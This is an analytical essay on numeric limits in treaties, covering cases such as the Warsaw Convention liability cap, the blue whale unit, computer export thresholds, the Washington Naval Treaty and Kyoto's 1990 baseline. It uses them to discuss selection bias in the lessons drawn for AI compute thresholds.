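# Numeric treaty limits: which ones lasted, which failed, and how the choice of cases shapes the lessons for AI

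## What a numeric treaty limit consists of and what counts as holding

A numeric treaty limit is a number in an international agreement that caps something, sets a schedule for reducing it, or triggers extra duties once a party passes it. Such numbers are common in arms control, pollution control, shipping and fishing. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The shipping convention MARPOL allows at most 0.50% sulphur in ship fuel across most of the world's seas. Some governments have begun to write similar numbers into rules for AI, based on how many calculations are used to train a model.

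Critics of fixed numeric limits say that a number goes out of date and locks in any mistake its drafters made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this criticism of the European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is fixed while the computation used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. Some supporters of limits agree that numbers go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a mechanism for pausing AI training, predicts that technical progress will soon make any fixed threshold obsolete and recommends giving regulators the power to revise it quickly.

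Defenders answer that most numeric limits worked and that people remember only the ones that failed, which would be a case of selection bias (error caused by how cases are chosen). They can draw on older work about treaties in general. The lawyer Louis Henkin thought that almost all nations keep almost all their international obligations almost all of the time. Raustiala (2000) quotes that line in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* in order to question it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, are also sceptical, but they accept the finding of what they call the managerial school that states mostly comply and that threats of punishment have had little to do with it.

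The two sides disagree partly because they are using different standards. The critics mostly mean that a number no longer served its purpose, and the defenders mostly mean that states obeyed it, so both can be right about the same number.

The critics' worry draws on an argument that the British scholar David Collingridge published in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) attributes this later difficulty to the interests that form around a technology once people depend on it. A treaty limit can suffer from both problems, because negotiators choose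 the number while they know little, and industries and ministries then organize around it. Parson thinks the record refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, because industrial democracies have brought many such risks under control, though often late. Collingridge himself responded to the dilemma by recommending decisions that people can correct later.

### The parts of a limit

An invented fishing quota illustrates the parts of a numeric limit. Three states fish the same stock of herring. Their scientists think the stock can lose about 40,000 tonnes a year and still replace itself, so the states sign a treaty that limits their combined herring landings to 40,000 tonnes a year, in whole weight, for ten years.

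The *measured quantity* is herring landed, meaning brought ashore. If crews land 40,000 tonnes and throw another 5,000 tonnes of small dead fish overboard, they have killed 45,000 tonnes, but the official count is 40,000. The *number* is 40,000, and the *unit* is tonnes of whole fish per year.

Some treaties calculate the number from a past level, called a *baseline*. The three states might have agreed to land 20% less than their average over the five years before the treaty. With an average of 50,000 tonnes, the limit would again be 40,000. But if the fleets expected the treaty and landed more beforehand, raising the average to 60,000, the same 20% cut would give a limit of 48,000.

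A *counting rule* converts real objects into the treaty's units. Herring boats in this example gut their fish at sea, so port inspectors weigh the gutted fish and multiply by a factor to estimate the whole weight. Suppose a whole herring weighs 1.25 times as much as a gutted one, but the treaty's annex gives the factor as 1.10. The fleets can then land 36,364 tonnes of gutted fish, which counts as 40,000 tonnes under the annex but came from about 45,450 tonnes of living herring. The error in the annex has effectively raised the quota by almost 14% without anyone cheating.

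The next part is the *revision procedure*, the steps by which the parties can change the number. The three states meet every year and can change theirs if all of them agree. This procedure matters more when the relevant facts change quickly, and with fish they can change very quickly. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reports that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which gives governments scientific advice on catches, recommended just over 174,000 tonnes of mackerel one year and just under 352,000 the next. A ten-year quota set at either figure would have differed from the advice for the other year by a factor of about two.

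Scientific advice does not determine the number, though. EU ministers weighed social and economic factors alongside the science when they agreed Baltic catch limits for 2027, according to *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (The Brussels Times, 2026). They raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71%, to a level still below what the scientists had recommended.

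The last part of a limit is its *expiry*. The herring quota ends after ten years unless the states renew it. When every party has a veto, the expiry clause determines who gains from deadlock. Under the ten-year term, a state that wants no limit can refuse to renew the quota and let it lapse. If the quota instead continued until all three states agreed to change it, a state that liked 40,000 tonnes could keep that limit by refusing every proposal.

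### Caps, triggers and proxies

The herring quota is a *cap*, meaning that the boats must stop fishing at 40,000 tonnes. A *trigger* is a number that a party may exceed, but doing so brings new duties. For example, the treaty might require every vessel to carry an observer once landings pass 30,000 tonnes in a year. The harm from a badly chosen number depends on which kind of limit it is. If the number is far too low, a cap puts crews out of work, while a trigger puts observers on boats that hardly need them.

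*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes AI thresholds as triggers in this sense: a rule compares a quantity with a value, and whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. Proposals for international AI agreements often want a cap as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight of them, four of which name numbers. Two of those four would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation and ban training above 10²⁷. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.)

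A treaty's wording does not always show which kind of number it sets. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing for Antarctic krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. By its own account (CCAMLR 2025), governments in 1991 limited the catch in the main fishing area to 1.5 million tonnes a season. They also agreed on a trigger: if the catch in three parts of that area passed 620,000 tonnes, they would need limits for smaller zones, because concentrated fishing could harm the animals that feed there. In the later wording of CCAMLR (2024), the overall limit is 5.61 million tonnes, but the fishery has to stay within 620,000 until governments agree how to divide the catch among smaller zones. The 620,000 is still called a "trigger level", but it now works as a cap, and the 5.61 million has no practical effect until they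 agree.

A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for the thing the parties care about. Suppose the herring states had found landings too hard to check and had instead limited fishing effort to 2,000 boat-days a year. At 20 tonnes per boat per day, the fleets would catch 40,000 tonnes. If better sonar then raised the daily catch to 30 tonnes, they would catch 60,000 tonnes without breaking the limit. Landed tonnes are a more direct measure, but they are also a proxy, for a stock that can replace itself. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the question to ask about a proxy is how easily it can stop tracking what the parties care about.

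Training computation is a proxy in the same way, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Early rules focused on the computation used for pre-training, the first long stage in which a language model learns from data, but other uses of computation have since become more important.

### Four tests of holding

The simplest test is *compliance*, or whether the parties stayed within the limit by the agreed count. It is also the easiest test to pass for bad reasons. Raustiala gives the example of whaling, where for most of the treaties' history governments set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, and compliance appeared nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so a compliance record is only as reliable as the count behind it.

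A limit passes the *purpose* test if it keeps serving the aim for which the parties chose it. Suppose that in year four warmer water halves the herring stock, which can now sustain a catch of only 20,000 tonnes a year. The three states keep landing exactly 40,000 tonnes. They pass the compliance test every year until the herring are gone, but the limit fails the purpose test because it no longer protects the stock.

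A limit passes the *counterfactual* test if the parties behaved differently than they would have without it. Raustiala calls a rule effective only if it changes behavior in this way, and notes that after the Soviet collapse the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had closed. Downs and colleagues similarly define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence. Their analogy is a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so a clean record may only show that they chose easy ones.

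Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, the situation at signing or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. They can also give very different results. If the herring catch was 42,000 tonnes at signing and had been growing by 3,000 a year, a quota of 40,000 tonnes was a cut of 2,000 from the catch at signing. If the trend had continued, the catch would have reached 57,000 after five years, so measured against the trend the cut was 17,000.

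A limit can also fail on compliance but pass on the counterfactual. If the three states land 45,000 tonnes every year but would have landed 60,000 without the treaty, they break it every year and still catch 15,000 tonnes less. Raustiala thinks speed limits work this way, since most drivers exceed them but they still slow traffic. Montana ran something close to an experiment when it replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of drivers going above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%, so most drivers barely changed their speed and a few changed it a lot. Many of the fastest drivers came from other states, perhaps to drive fast, which makes the comparison less reliable.

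A limit passes on *lifespan* if it lasts as long as the parties intended. A ten-year quota that expires on schedule passes even if nobody renews it, but one that collapses in year three fails, however well it worked until then.

The krill limit gets a different result on nearly every test, but it does well on compliance. The fleet reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time in 2025, and the fishery closed, according to the campaign group ASOC in *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm*. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fleet reached the limit again on 12 August 2026 and the fishery closed more than three months early.

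On the counterfactual test, the limit can have held back little fishing before 2025, because no fleet had reached it, but it has clearly cut seasons short since then. It looks weakest when judged against its purpose. The worry in 1991 was crowded fishing, which a total for the whole area does little to prevent. A separate rule used to spread the catch out, but it expired in late 2024 after China and Russia blocked its renewal.

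Governments meant the 620,000 limit as a stopgap, and it is still in force. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that their talks in October 2026 again ended without revised fishing rules. Because decisions require consensus, deadlock ended the rule that had an expiry date but kept the 620,000 limit, which has none, in place.

### Misfires and political breakdowns

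A *misfire* is a numeric limit that stopped serving its purpose because of a fault in the number, the measured quantity, the unit, the baseline or the counting rule. The test for most cases is whether the limit would have done its job if every party had obeyed the text to the letter. The limit with the wrong gutting factor would not have, nor would the limit in boat-days after the new sonar, so both are misfires. The quota that was right at signing but wrong after the water warmed is also a misfire, even if one state's veto at the yearly meeting kept it wrong.

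In a *political breakdown*, the agreement fails even though the number was sound. Suppose 40,000 tonnes is still the right figure in year six, but one state demands half the catch instead of a third, the other two refuse, and the first state leaves. The herring may suffer as much as in any misfire, but a better number would not have prevented it.

Whaling fits neither label well. If governments set the quotas at what the industry was already catching, the quotas did roughly what those governments wanted, and "shallow" describes them better.

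Real disputes tend to be harder to classify than the invented one. Russia set its own mackerel quota for 2026 at 67,548 tonnes, which it put at 22.5% of the total allowable catch for all fleets. Other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, according to *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The dispute appears to be about shares, but the total may also have been too high, because Russia's percentage implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes and the ICES advice for that year was just over 174,000. Even so, calling it a misfire would be rash, because ICES has since found the spawning stock to be above its precautionary limit and doubled its advice.

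The hardest cases to classify are those where a fault in the number causes the political breakdown. Imagine that herring move north as the sea warms, but the treaty still divides the catch by where the fish lived thirty years ago. The northern state now has most of the herring in its waters but only a third of the quota, so it withdraws. The total of 40,000 was sound, but the shares were based on outdated locations. One historian will classify this as a political failure and another as a failure of the numbers, so a short list of famous failures can look quite different depending on who classifies them.

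## Five numeric limits that failed, and what broke in each

Arguments that fixed numeric limits fail rest on a handful of cases. The five examined here are the 1929 cap on airlines' liability, the whaling commission's blue whale unit, the Western export thresholds for computers, the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1990 baseline of the Kyoto Protocol. Such arguments also often cite the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact a year before the Pact dissolved. The five limits failed in different ways, and it is debatable whether the number itself was what failed in the Washington and Kyoto cases.

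### The airline liability cap of 1929

Under the *Warsaw Convention* (1929), an airline owed at most 125,000 francs for the death or injury of a passenger on an international flight. The cap fell away if the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct, and airline and passenger could agree on a higher one. The franc here meant a weight of gold, 65½ milligrams at 90% purity, so the cap came to

125,000 × 0.0655 g × 0.90 ≈ 7,369 g of pure gold,

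or about 237 troy ounces. At the official American price of $20.67 an ounce, that was roughly $4,900. President Roosevelt raised the official price to $35 in January 1934, which lifted the cap to about $8,300, and there it stayed for almost forty years.

This arrangement was sensible for 1929. A treaty paper before the Australian Parliament calls the limits appropriate for an era when claims could have ruined a young industry. The drafters chose gold because no single country controlled it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corp* (1984). They did not expect the number to last. A French delegate at Warsaw described the treaty as "drawn for a few years".

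The unit failed because the official gold price stayed fixed while other prices rose. By the purchasing-power figures in the Court's opinion, $8,300 in 1934 was equivalent to about $30,600 in 1974, but the cap had risen only to $10,000 by then.

Then it became unclear how much 125,000 gold francs were worth. From 1968 gold had two prices, an official one for central banks and a market one for everybody else, and in 1978 the United States abolished the official price. At the last official price of $42.22 an ounce, the limit was $10,000. At the market price in March 1978, about $182, it was $43,000, and at the peak of $850 in early 1980 it was just over $200,000.

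The Supreme Court chose between these prices in a dispute over cargo, which had its own cap of 250 gold francs per kilogram. In 1979 the airline TWA lost 714 pounds of collectors' coins and similar items belonging to Franklin Mint, which sued for $250,000. The Court used the last official price and awarded $6,475.98. It reasoned that a cap tied to the gold market would turn every airline and shipper into a speculator. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the majority had rewritten the treaty, which is hard to deny on the text alone.

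A good revision procedure could have dealt with all this in the 1950s. Under the Convention, states could only call a new conference, and any amendment would bind only those that ratified it. The official history in the U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000) mostly lists attempts to raise the cap. The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled it to $16,600, which the United States found too low. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Convention, and it withdrew the notice only when the airlines serving the country promised to pay proven damages of up to $75,000. A 1971 protocol would have raised the cap to $100,000, but very few states ratified it.

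The piecemeal amendments also damaged the uniformity the Convention was supposed to create. The U.S. Senate's *The Hague Protocol* (2002) recounts an appeals court ruling that the United States and South Korea had no air-carriage treaty with each other, because the United States had joined the original text and South Korea only the amended one.

The airlines eventually waived the passenger cap themselves, under agreements that Washington approved in 1997. By March 2002 the signatories made up more than 90% of the world industry. The waivers were legal, so the cap's compliance record is almost spotless. The cap also passes the counterfactual test, as its cargo counterpart did in Franklin Mint's case. Whether it served its purpose depends on the date, because it probably sheltered a fragile industry at first and later sheltered a rich one at the expense of crash victims. The result for lifespan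 is the oddest, since a number meant for a few years lasted about seventy, and that long life was part of the failure.

### The inflation review that replaced it

The Montreal Convention of 1999 (FCDO 2004) does not cap compensation for death or injury. It sets a threshold of 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund defines by a basket of major currencies. Below the threshold, an airline must pay whether or not it was at fault. Above it, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The threshold is therefore closer to a trigger than to a cap, although delay, baggage and cargo still have true caps.

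Article 24 adjusts the limits for inflation. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, calculates how much consumer prices in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR have risen since the last revision. If the rise is more than 10%, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits, which take effect six months later unless a majority of the parties object within the first three months. One third of the parties can also ask for an early revision once inflation has passed 30%.

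The latest revision shows the arithmetic. Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999* gives the inflation factor as 17.9%, and the line for death and injury then stood at 128,821 SDR:

128,821 × 1.179 ≈ 151,880 SDR.

That was about $205,000 at the September 2024 exchange rate. The same factor raised the baggage cap from 1,288 SDR to 1,519. ICAO sent out its proposal on 28 June 2024. It reported in a letter of 16 October, *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024), that no majority had objected, and the limits changed on 28 December. ICAO counted 140 parties, so blocking the change would have required 71 objections.

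The limits had been raised twice before. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Inflation Adjustments to Liability Limits Governed by the Montreal Convention* (2009) put the first increase at about 13%. The limits then did not change for ten years, until a 13.9% increase that Eckert Seamans' *ICAO Revises Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2019) describes. Together, the three increases have raised the limits by just over half without any new ratifications.

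The procedure corrects only for inflation, so if 100,000 SDR was the wrong figure in 1999, the review preserves the mistake. Governments may also need time to update their own laws. In Britain, the order certifying the 2019 figures dates from 2021, according to the *Explanatory Note* to the order that adopts the 2024 figures.

### The blue whale unit

The whaling case began with a unit of measurement that worked. Around 1930, Norwegian and British whaling companies had flooded the market with whale oil, so they agreed to restrict production to hold up the price. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the blue whale unit to those talks. The companies estimated that one blue whale gave about 110 barrels of oil, as much as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. In the first season, 1932/33, a unit gave 116.4 barrels, about 6% more than estimated,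 and the companies raised their figure to 115 the next year.

Governments then adopted this measure of oil to protect whales. In 1944 they agreed on a single Antarctic limit of 16,000 units for the seasons after the war. The International Whaling Commission, created by a 1946 convention, inherited both the unit and the number. Governments had respectable reasons for choosing them. Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, explains that the war had sunk many of the factory ships, so a limit of two thirds of the average pre-war catch did not hurt the remaining fleets. A single unit also avoided discriminating between companies or nations.

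The number itself was less well founded. Norway proposed a catch limit of 16,000, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000, but according to Holt, all three cared more about having a limit than about what it was. The three scientists who came up with the figure knew neither the size nor the condition of the stocks. The Norwegian among them admitted that if they had guessed too high, whaling would "soon be a thing of the past". The scientists assumed that governments could change the number later.

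The unit did not show which species were being killed. If blue whales fall to a tenth of their former number, a quota of 16,000 units stays the same, and fleets that might once have filled it with 16,000 blue whales can fill it with 32,000 fin whales or 96,000 sei whales. Nothing protects the remaining blue whales. As long as fin whales pay for the voyage, a gunner who comes across a blue whale will still shoot it, because he gets as much oil from that one chase as from chasing two fin whales.

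The animal-welfare group HSI reports that Japanese expeditions with 172 catcher boats found only 20 blue whales in the 1964–65 season, and that the fleets hunted smaller species more heavily once blue whales were off limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Survival Questioned* reports that in 1989 the commission's scientists put both blue and fin whales at "only a very small fraction" of their numbers before whaling.

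The whaling governments were to blame as well as the unit. They could change the quota each season by a three-quarters vote, and Gambell, who worked at the commission, writes that they kept it far too high while the stocks visibly declined. A government that disliked a change could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. Because the convention forbade the commission to divide the quota between fleets, each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the quota ran out. The dispute over shares grew so bad that Norway and the Netherlands withdrew in 1959, and for two seasons there was no limit.

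When independent scientists finally worked out how much catch the stocks could sustain, the whaling countries refused to cut the limit that far, and the other members refused to vote for one much higher. In 1965 the commission agreed to bring catches below the sustainable level over three years. It did not drop the unit and set limits by species until 1972. Tønnessen and Johnsen, two historians whom Holt quotes, observe that each time governments lowered the limit, the fleets had already proved unable to reach it.

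The unit therefore fails the purpose test about as badly as a limit can. Reported compliance was good, except that the Soviet figures were false. Raustiala's verdict that the quotas matched what the industry wanted needs a small correction, because fleets raced for shares of the total and would not have done so if it had not limited their catch. The quota must have held back some whaling in the 1950s, though never enough. The unit stayed in use for many years after it had stopped being useful.

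A better unit might have saved the blue whale, but it would not have been enough to manage a whaling industry. In 1974 the commission adopted a procedure that set a limit for each stock at 90% of the largest catch the stock could sustain. The estimates varied widely from year to year, and by the early 1980s the scientists could hardly agree on any figure. The commission then set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. Under the blue whale unit, uncertainty had always been an argument for leaving the limit unchanged. The formula that the commission adopted in 1991 as the core of a future system instead lowers the limit when surveys are out of date. If more than ten years pass without a new survey, the limit falls each year by a fifth of the recent average catch until it reaches zero.

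### Export thresholds for computers

Governments changed the numeric limits for computers constantly and still had trouble. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. It closed in March 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Neither was a binding treaty. The members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and each government applied them through its own licensing law. A company needed a licence to sell a computer above the threshold.

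In the early 1990s, a speed threshold seemed like a good way to identify dangerous computers. Only a few American and Japanese companies built supercomputers, and the buyers governments worried about wanted them for designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes. The thresholds were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The American thresholds rose as follows.

| Decision | MTOPS | What the number did |
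|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Defined a supercomputer in an arrangement with Japan |
| 1993 | 1,500 | Same definition |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Licence for civilian buyers in about fifty countries, including Russia and China (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Same (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same (12,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same, now for both kinds of buyer |
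| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. But from October 1995, the threshold for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. One of the numbers lasted only about five months.

The threshold failed for two reasons. Ordinary chips kept getting faster, so a limit that once covered only supercomputers began to cover business machines, and the government had to raise it or require licences for half the industry's exports. Raising the threshold could fix that for a while, but no increase could fix the second problem, which was in the quantity measured. MTOPS rated a single machine, so a buyer could link many small machines, each below the threshold, into a cluster as fast as one that needed a licence.

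The threshold came to reflect what governments could still control rather than what they feared. A weapons calculation that needed 1,000 MTOPS in 1990 still needed about 1,000 in 2000, but by then governments had raised the threshold many times higher because machines that could run it were on sale everywhere.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new metric that the Wassenaar members had agreed on, *adjusted peak performance*. It adds up the processors in a machine as

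APP = Σ Wᵢ × Rᵢ,

where R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind found in specialized supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The first threshold was 0.75. A machine built from ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, while a vector machine could reach only 0.83 trillion. This steered the rule back towards specialized hardware, although governments have since had to raise the new number too. It still measures the speed of a machine, whereas the AI thresholds count the total work in a training run.

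Exporters mostly complied, but an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to illegal sales to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The thresholds probably delayed some purchases in the early years but prevented few once clusters became common. Their record of achieving their purpose, or of changing what would have happened without them, is therefore weak and has worsened over time. The individual numbers were short-lived, but the practice of controlling computers by their speed has continued.

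### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons. The treaty measured a ship's displacement fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so that the fuel and water a navy needed for long voyages did not count against its limits.

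Capital ships suited a numeric limit because they were the most expensive weapons of the day, the accepted measure of naval strength, and impossible to build in secret. The three largest navies had also begun building programmes whose cost alarmed their treasuries. Under the treaty they scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the totals largely held until it expired at the end of 1936.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. Navies quickly adopted the maximum as their standard design and competed in building it. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not join that part. Some governments also cheated on the size of individual ships. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, for example, were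 well over 10,000 tons.

Whether the treaty misfired depends on what it was for. One aim in its preamble was to reduce the burdens of competition in armament. By that standard the measured quantity was too narrow, because all five navies could have complied and still raced to build cruisers. But a cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so moving the competition to cruisers presumably still saved money. Three of the five parties also agreed to limit cruisers eight years later.

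The treaty seems to have failed for political reasons. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, because it wanted parity with Britain and the United States. By then it had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Probably no tonnage figure would have been acceptable to both Japan and the United States.

Yet the number may have played a part in that too. Japan's naval leaders had wanted 70% of the American total in 1922, and they got 60%. Officers who resented the ratio spent the next decade campaigning against it. As with herring, a dispute over shares brought down an otherwise sound total. On balance, the cap on capital ships looks like a success, judged by compliance and by what would have happened without it, and it lasted its full written term. The wider aim of ending naval competition failed, but limiting battleship tonnage could not have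 achieved that alone.

### Kyoto's 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialized country a greenhouse gas allowance for the years 2008 to 2012. For most of them the calculation was

allowance = emissions in 1990 × agreed percentage × 5 years.

Russia and Ukraine each promised only to keep their average annual emissions to no more than 100 percent of their 1990 level. Russia emitted the equivalent of about 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, so its allowance for the five years was roughly 16.6 billion tonnes.

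The Soviet economy collapsed just after the baseline year. By the time the five years began, Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were less than half of theirs. Both countries ended up with allowances they did not need, which critics called "hot air". Russia had between five and six billion tonnes of them, more than the whole European Union emitted in a year, and Ukraine had about two and a half billion.

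The surplus mattered because countries could trade allowances. If Japan was a million tonnes over its limit, it could cut that much at home or buy allowances for it from Ukraine. Allowances freed up by real cuts in Ukraine would have had the same effect on the atmosphere as cuts in Japan. But Ukraine's factories had closed years earlier, so the purchase would have let Japan emit more while nobody emitted less. One bad baseline could therefore weaken the limits of countries whose own baselines were fine. In practice, many buyers avoided these allowances, and most of the surplus went unsold.

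The choice of 1990 as the base year was reasonable, since the UN climate convention of 1992 already used it and governments had data for it. Setting Russia's limit at 100% of its 1990 emissions is harder to explain as an innocent mistake. By 1997 Russian emissions had already fallen by about a third, and the negotiators knew it. Some expected the economy to recover and emissions to rise back to the limit. Others saw the generous allowance as a concession needed to get Russia to join. Russia's membership did matter, because the protocol could take effect only once countries with 55% of the industrialized world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, this was impossible without Russia, which ratified in 2004.

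The limits barely changed how much Russia and Ukraine emitted, so the baseline failed as a limit on their emissions. It was perhaps a success as a bargain, and the first period ran its full term. Both countries complied without effort, much as Raustiala found with other environmental treaties after the Soviet collapse.

Governments corrected the baseline problem in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which covered 2013 to 2020. It cancelled any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine's new target was 76% of its 1990 level, or about 5.6 billion tonnes over eight years, while its recent emissions implied a total of about 3.2 billion. The rule would have cancelled the difference of 2.4 billion. It did not affect Russia, which took no target for the second period. The amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the parties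 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to cover.

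## How the choice of cases biases the lessons

The five failures are good evidence that numeric limits can fail, but much weaker evidence that they usually do, because people cite these cases for having failed. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases by the result one is trying to explain.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested some respected theories on fuller sets of cases to see how far this practice can mislead. One theory was that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars had concluded this after studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico to find out why a few poor countries had grown so fast. All five governments had kept workers and unions under tight control during the boom years.

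Geddes scored labor repression in each developing country from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The simple pattern that had suggested repression helps growth therefore disappeared in the wider set of countries. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since repression might still matter once other causes are taken into account.

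As in the East Asian result, choosing a fast-growing region biases a sample even if nobody picked the countries for their growth. Similarly, a list of limits drawn only from fisheries could mislead if limits on fish fail unusually often.

The more repressive of the original five countries did not grow faster than the others, but it would also be a mistake to conclude from this that repression has no effect on growth. People can easily make the same two mistakes with numeric limits. Someone who knows only the airline cap will blame its failure on its slow revision procedure. Someone who knows all five failures may decide that revision makes no difference, because governments could change the whaling quota every season and sometimes changed the computer thresholds within months. Neither conclusion is safe without also looking at limits that held.

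Studying only the limits that misfired can't show whether limits without a quick revision procedure misfire more often. Suppose that 20 out of 100 limits misfired, and that 15 of those 20 had no such procedure. If 60 of the 80 successful limits also had none, then limits misfired 20% of the time both without the procedure (15 of 75) and with it (5 of 25). If only 20 of the successful limits had none, the misfire rates are 43% without the procedure (15 of 35) and 8% with it (5 of 65). The 20 misfires are the same in both cases, so we would have to look at the successful limits to tell which case is true.

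A study's end date is also a choice. Geddes's example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that countries eventually bring inflation under control as rival groups learn that nobody gains from it. His history of inflation in Chile ended in 1961, after two unusually calm years. Inflation then rose again, and the Chilean case no longer supported his argument. Similarly, a historian writing about the airline cap in 1935 would have found few problems with it.

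### How fame inflates the share of misfires

Most people who argue about treaty limits do not draw a sample at all. They use the cases they have heard of, and the effect of this is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of all limits that misfire, *f* the probability that a misfire becomes famous and *s* the probability that a success does. Then

share of misfires among famous limits = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

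If 20 of 100 limits misfire, and half of the misfires but only one in twenty of the successes become famous, the famous cases will be 10 misfires and 4 successes. Misfires would then make up 71% of the famous limits, although only 20% of all limits misfired.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Limits that misfire (*p*) | Misfires that become famous (*f*) | Successes that become famous (*s*) | Misfires among famous limits |
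|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 6% |

Only the ratio of *f* to *s* matters, which is clearer if one writes the formula as odds:

odds of misfire among famous limits = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *f*/*s*.

A list of famous cases is compatible with almost any overall rate of failure until somebody estimates how much more likely misfires are than successes to become famous. Suppose that 71% of the famous limits are misfires. If misfires and successes are equally likely to become famous, 71% of all limits misfire. If misfires are ten times as likely to become famous, 20% of all limits misfire, and if they are fifty times as likely, about 5% do.

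For the general public, *f* is probably larger than *s*, because a limit that works produces few events to report, whereas the failure of the blue whale unit left the blue whale nearly extinct. But the last row of the table is also possible, because governments and treaty secretariats like to publicize their successes. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, is famous mainly because it worked. Someone who learned about treaties from diplomats may have a list biased in the opposite direction from someone who learned about them from critics of regulation.

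Bigger failures probably also become better known. Hardly anybody would take an interest in a quota that was 10% too high for three years, so the well-known failures may be worse than most.

### Failures that leave nothing to study

Other biases make numeric limits look better than they are. If governments cannot agree on a number, there is no treaty, and a study of treaties will miss the attempt. Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, tried to count such attempts using press releases, archived websites and leaked cables about talks involving the United States or Canada. Among the agreements that either country had at least begun to discuss, 80 of 120 investment treaties and 30 of 63 trade deals were in force. A later paper on trade deals alone, *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021), found that between 1980 and 2020, 35 were ratified and 31 were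 abandoned after a combined total of at least 161 years of talks.

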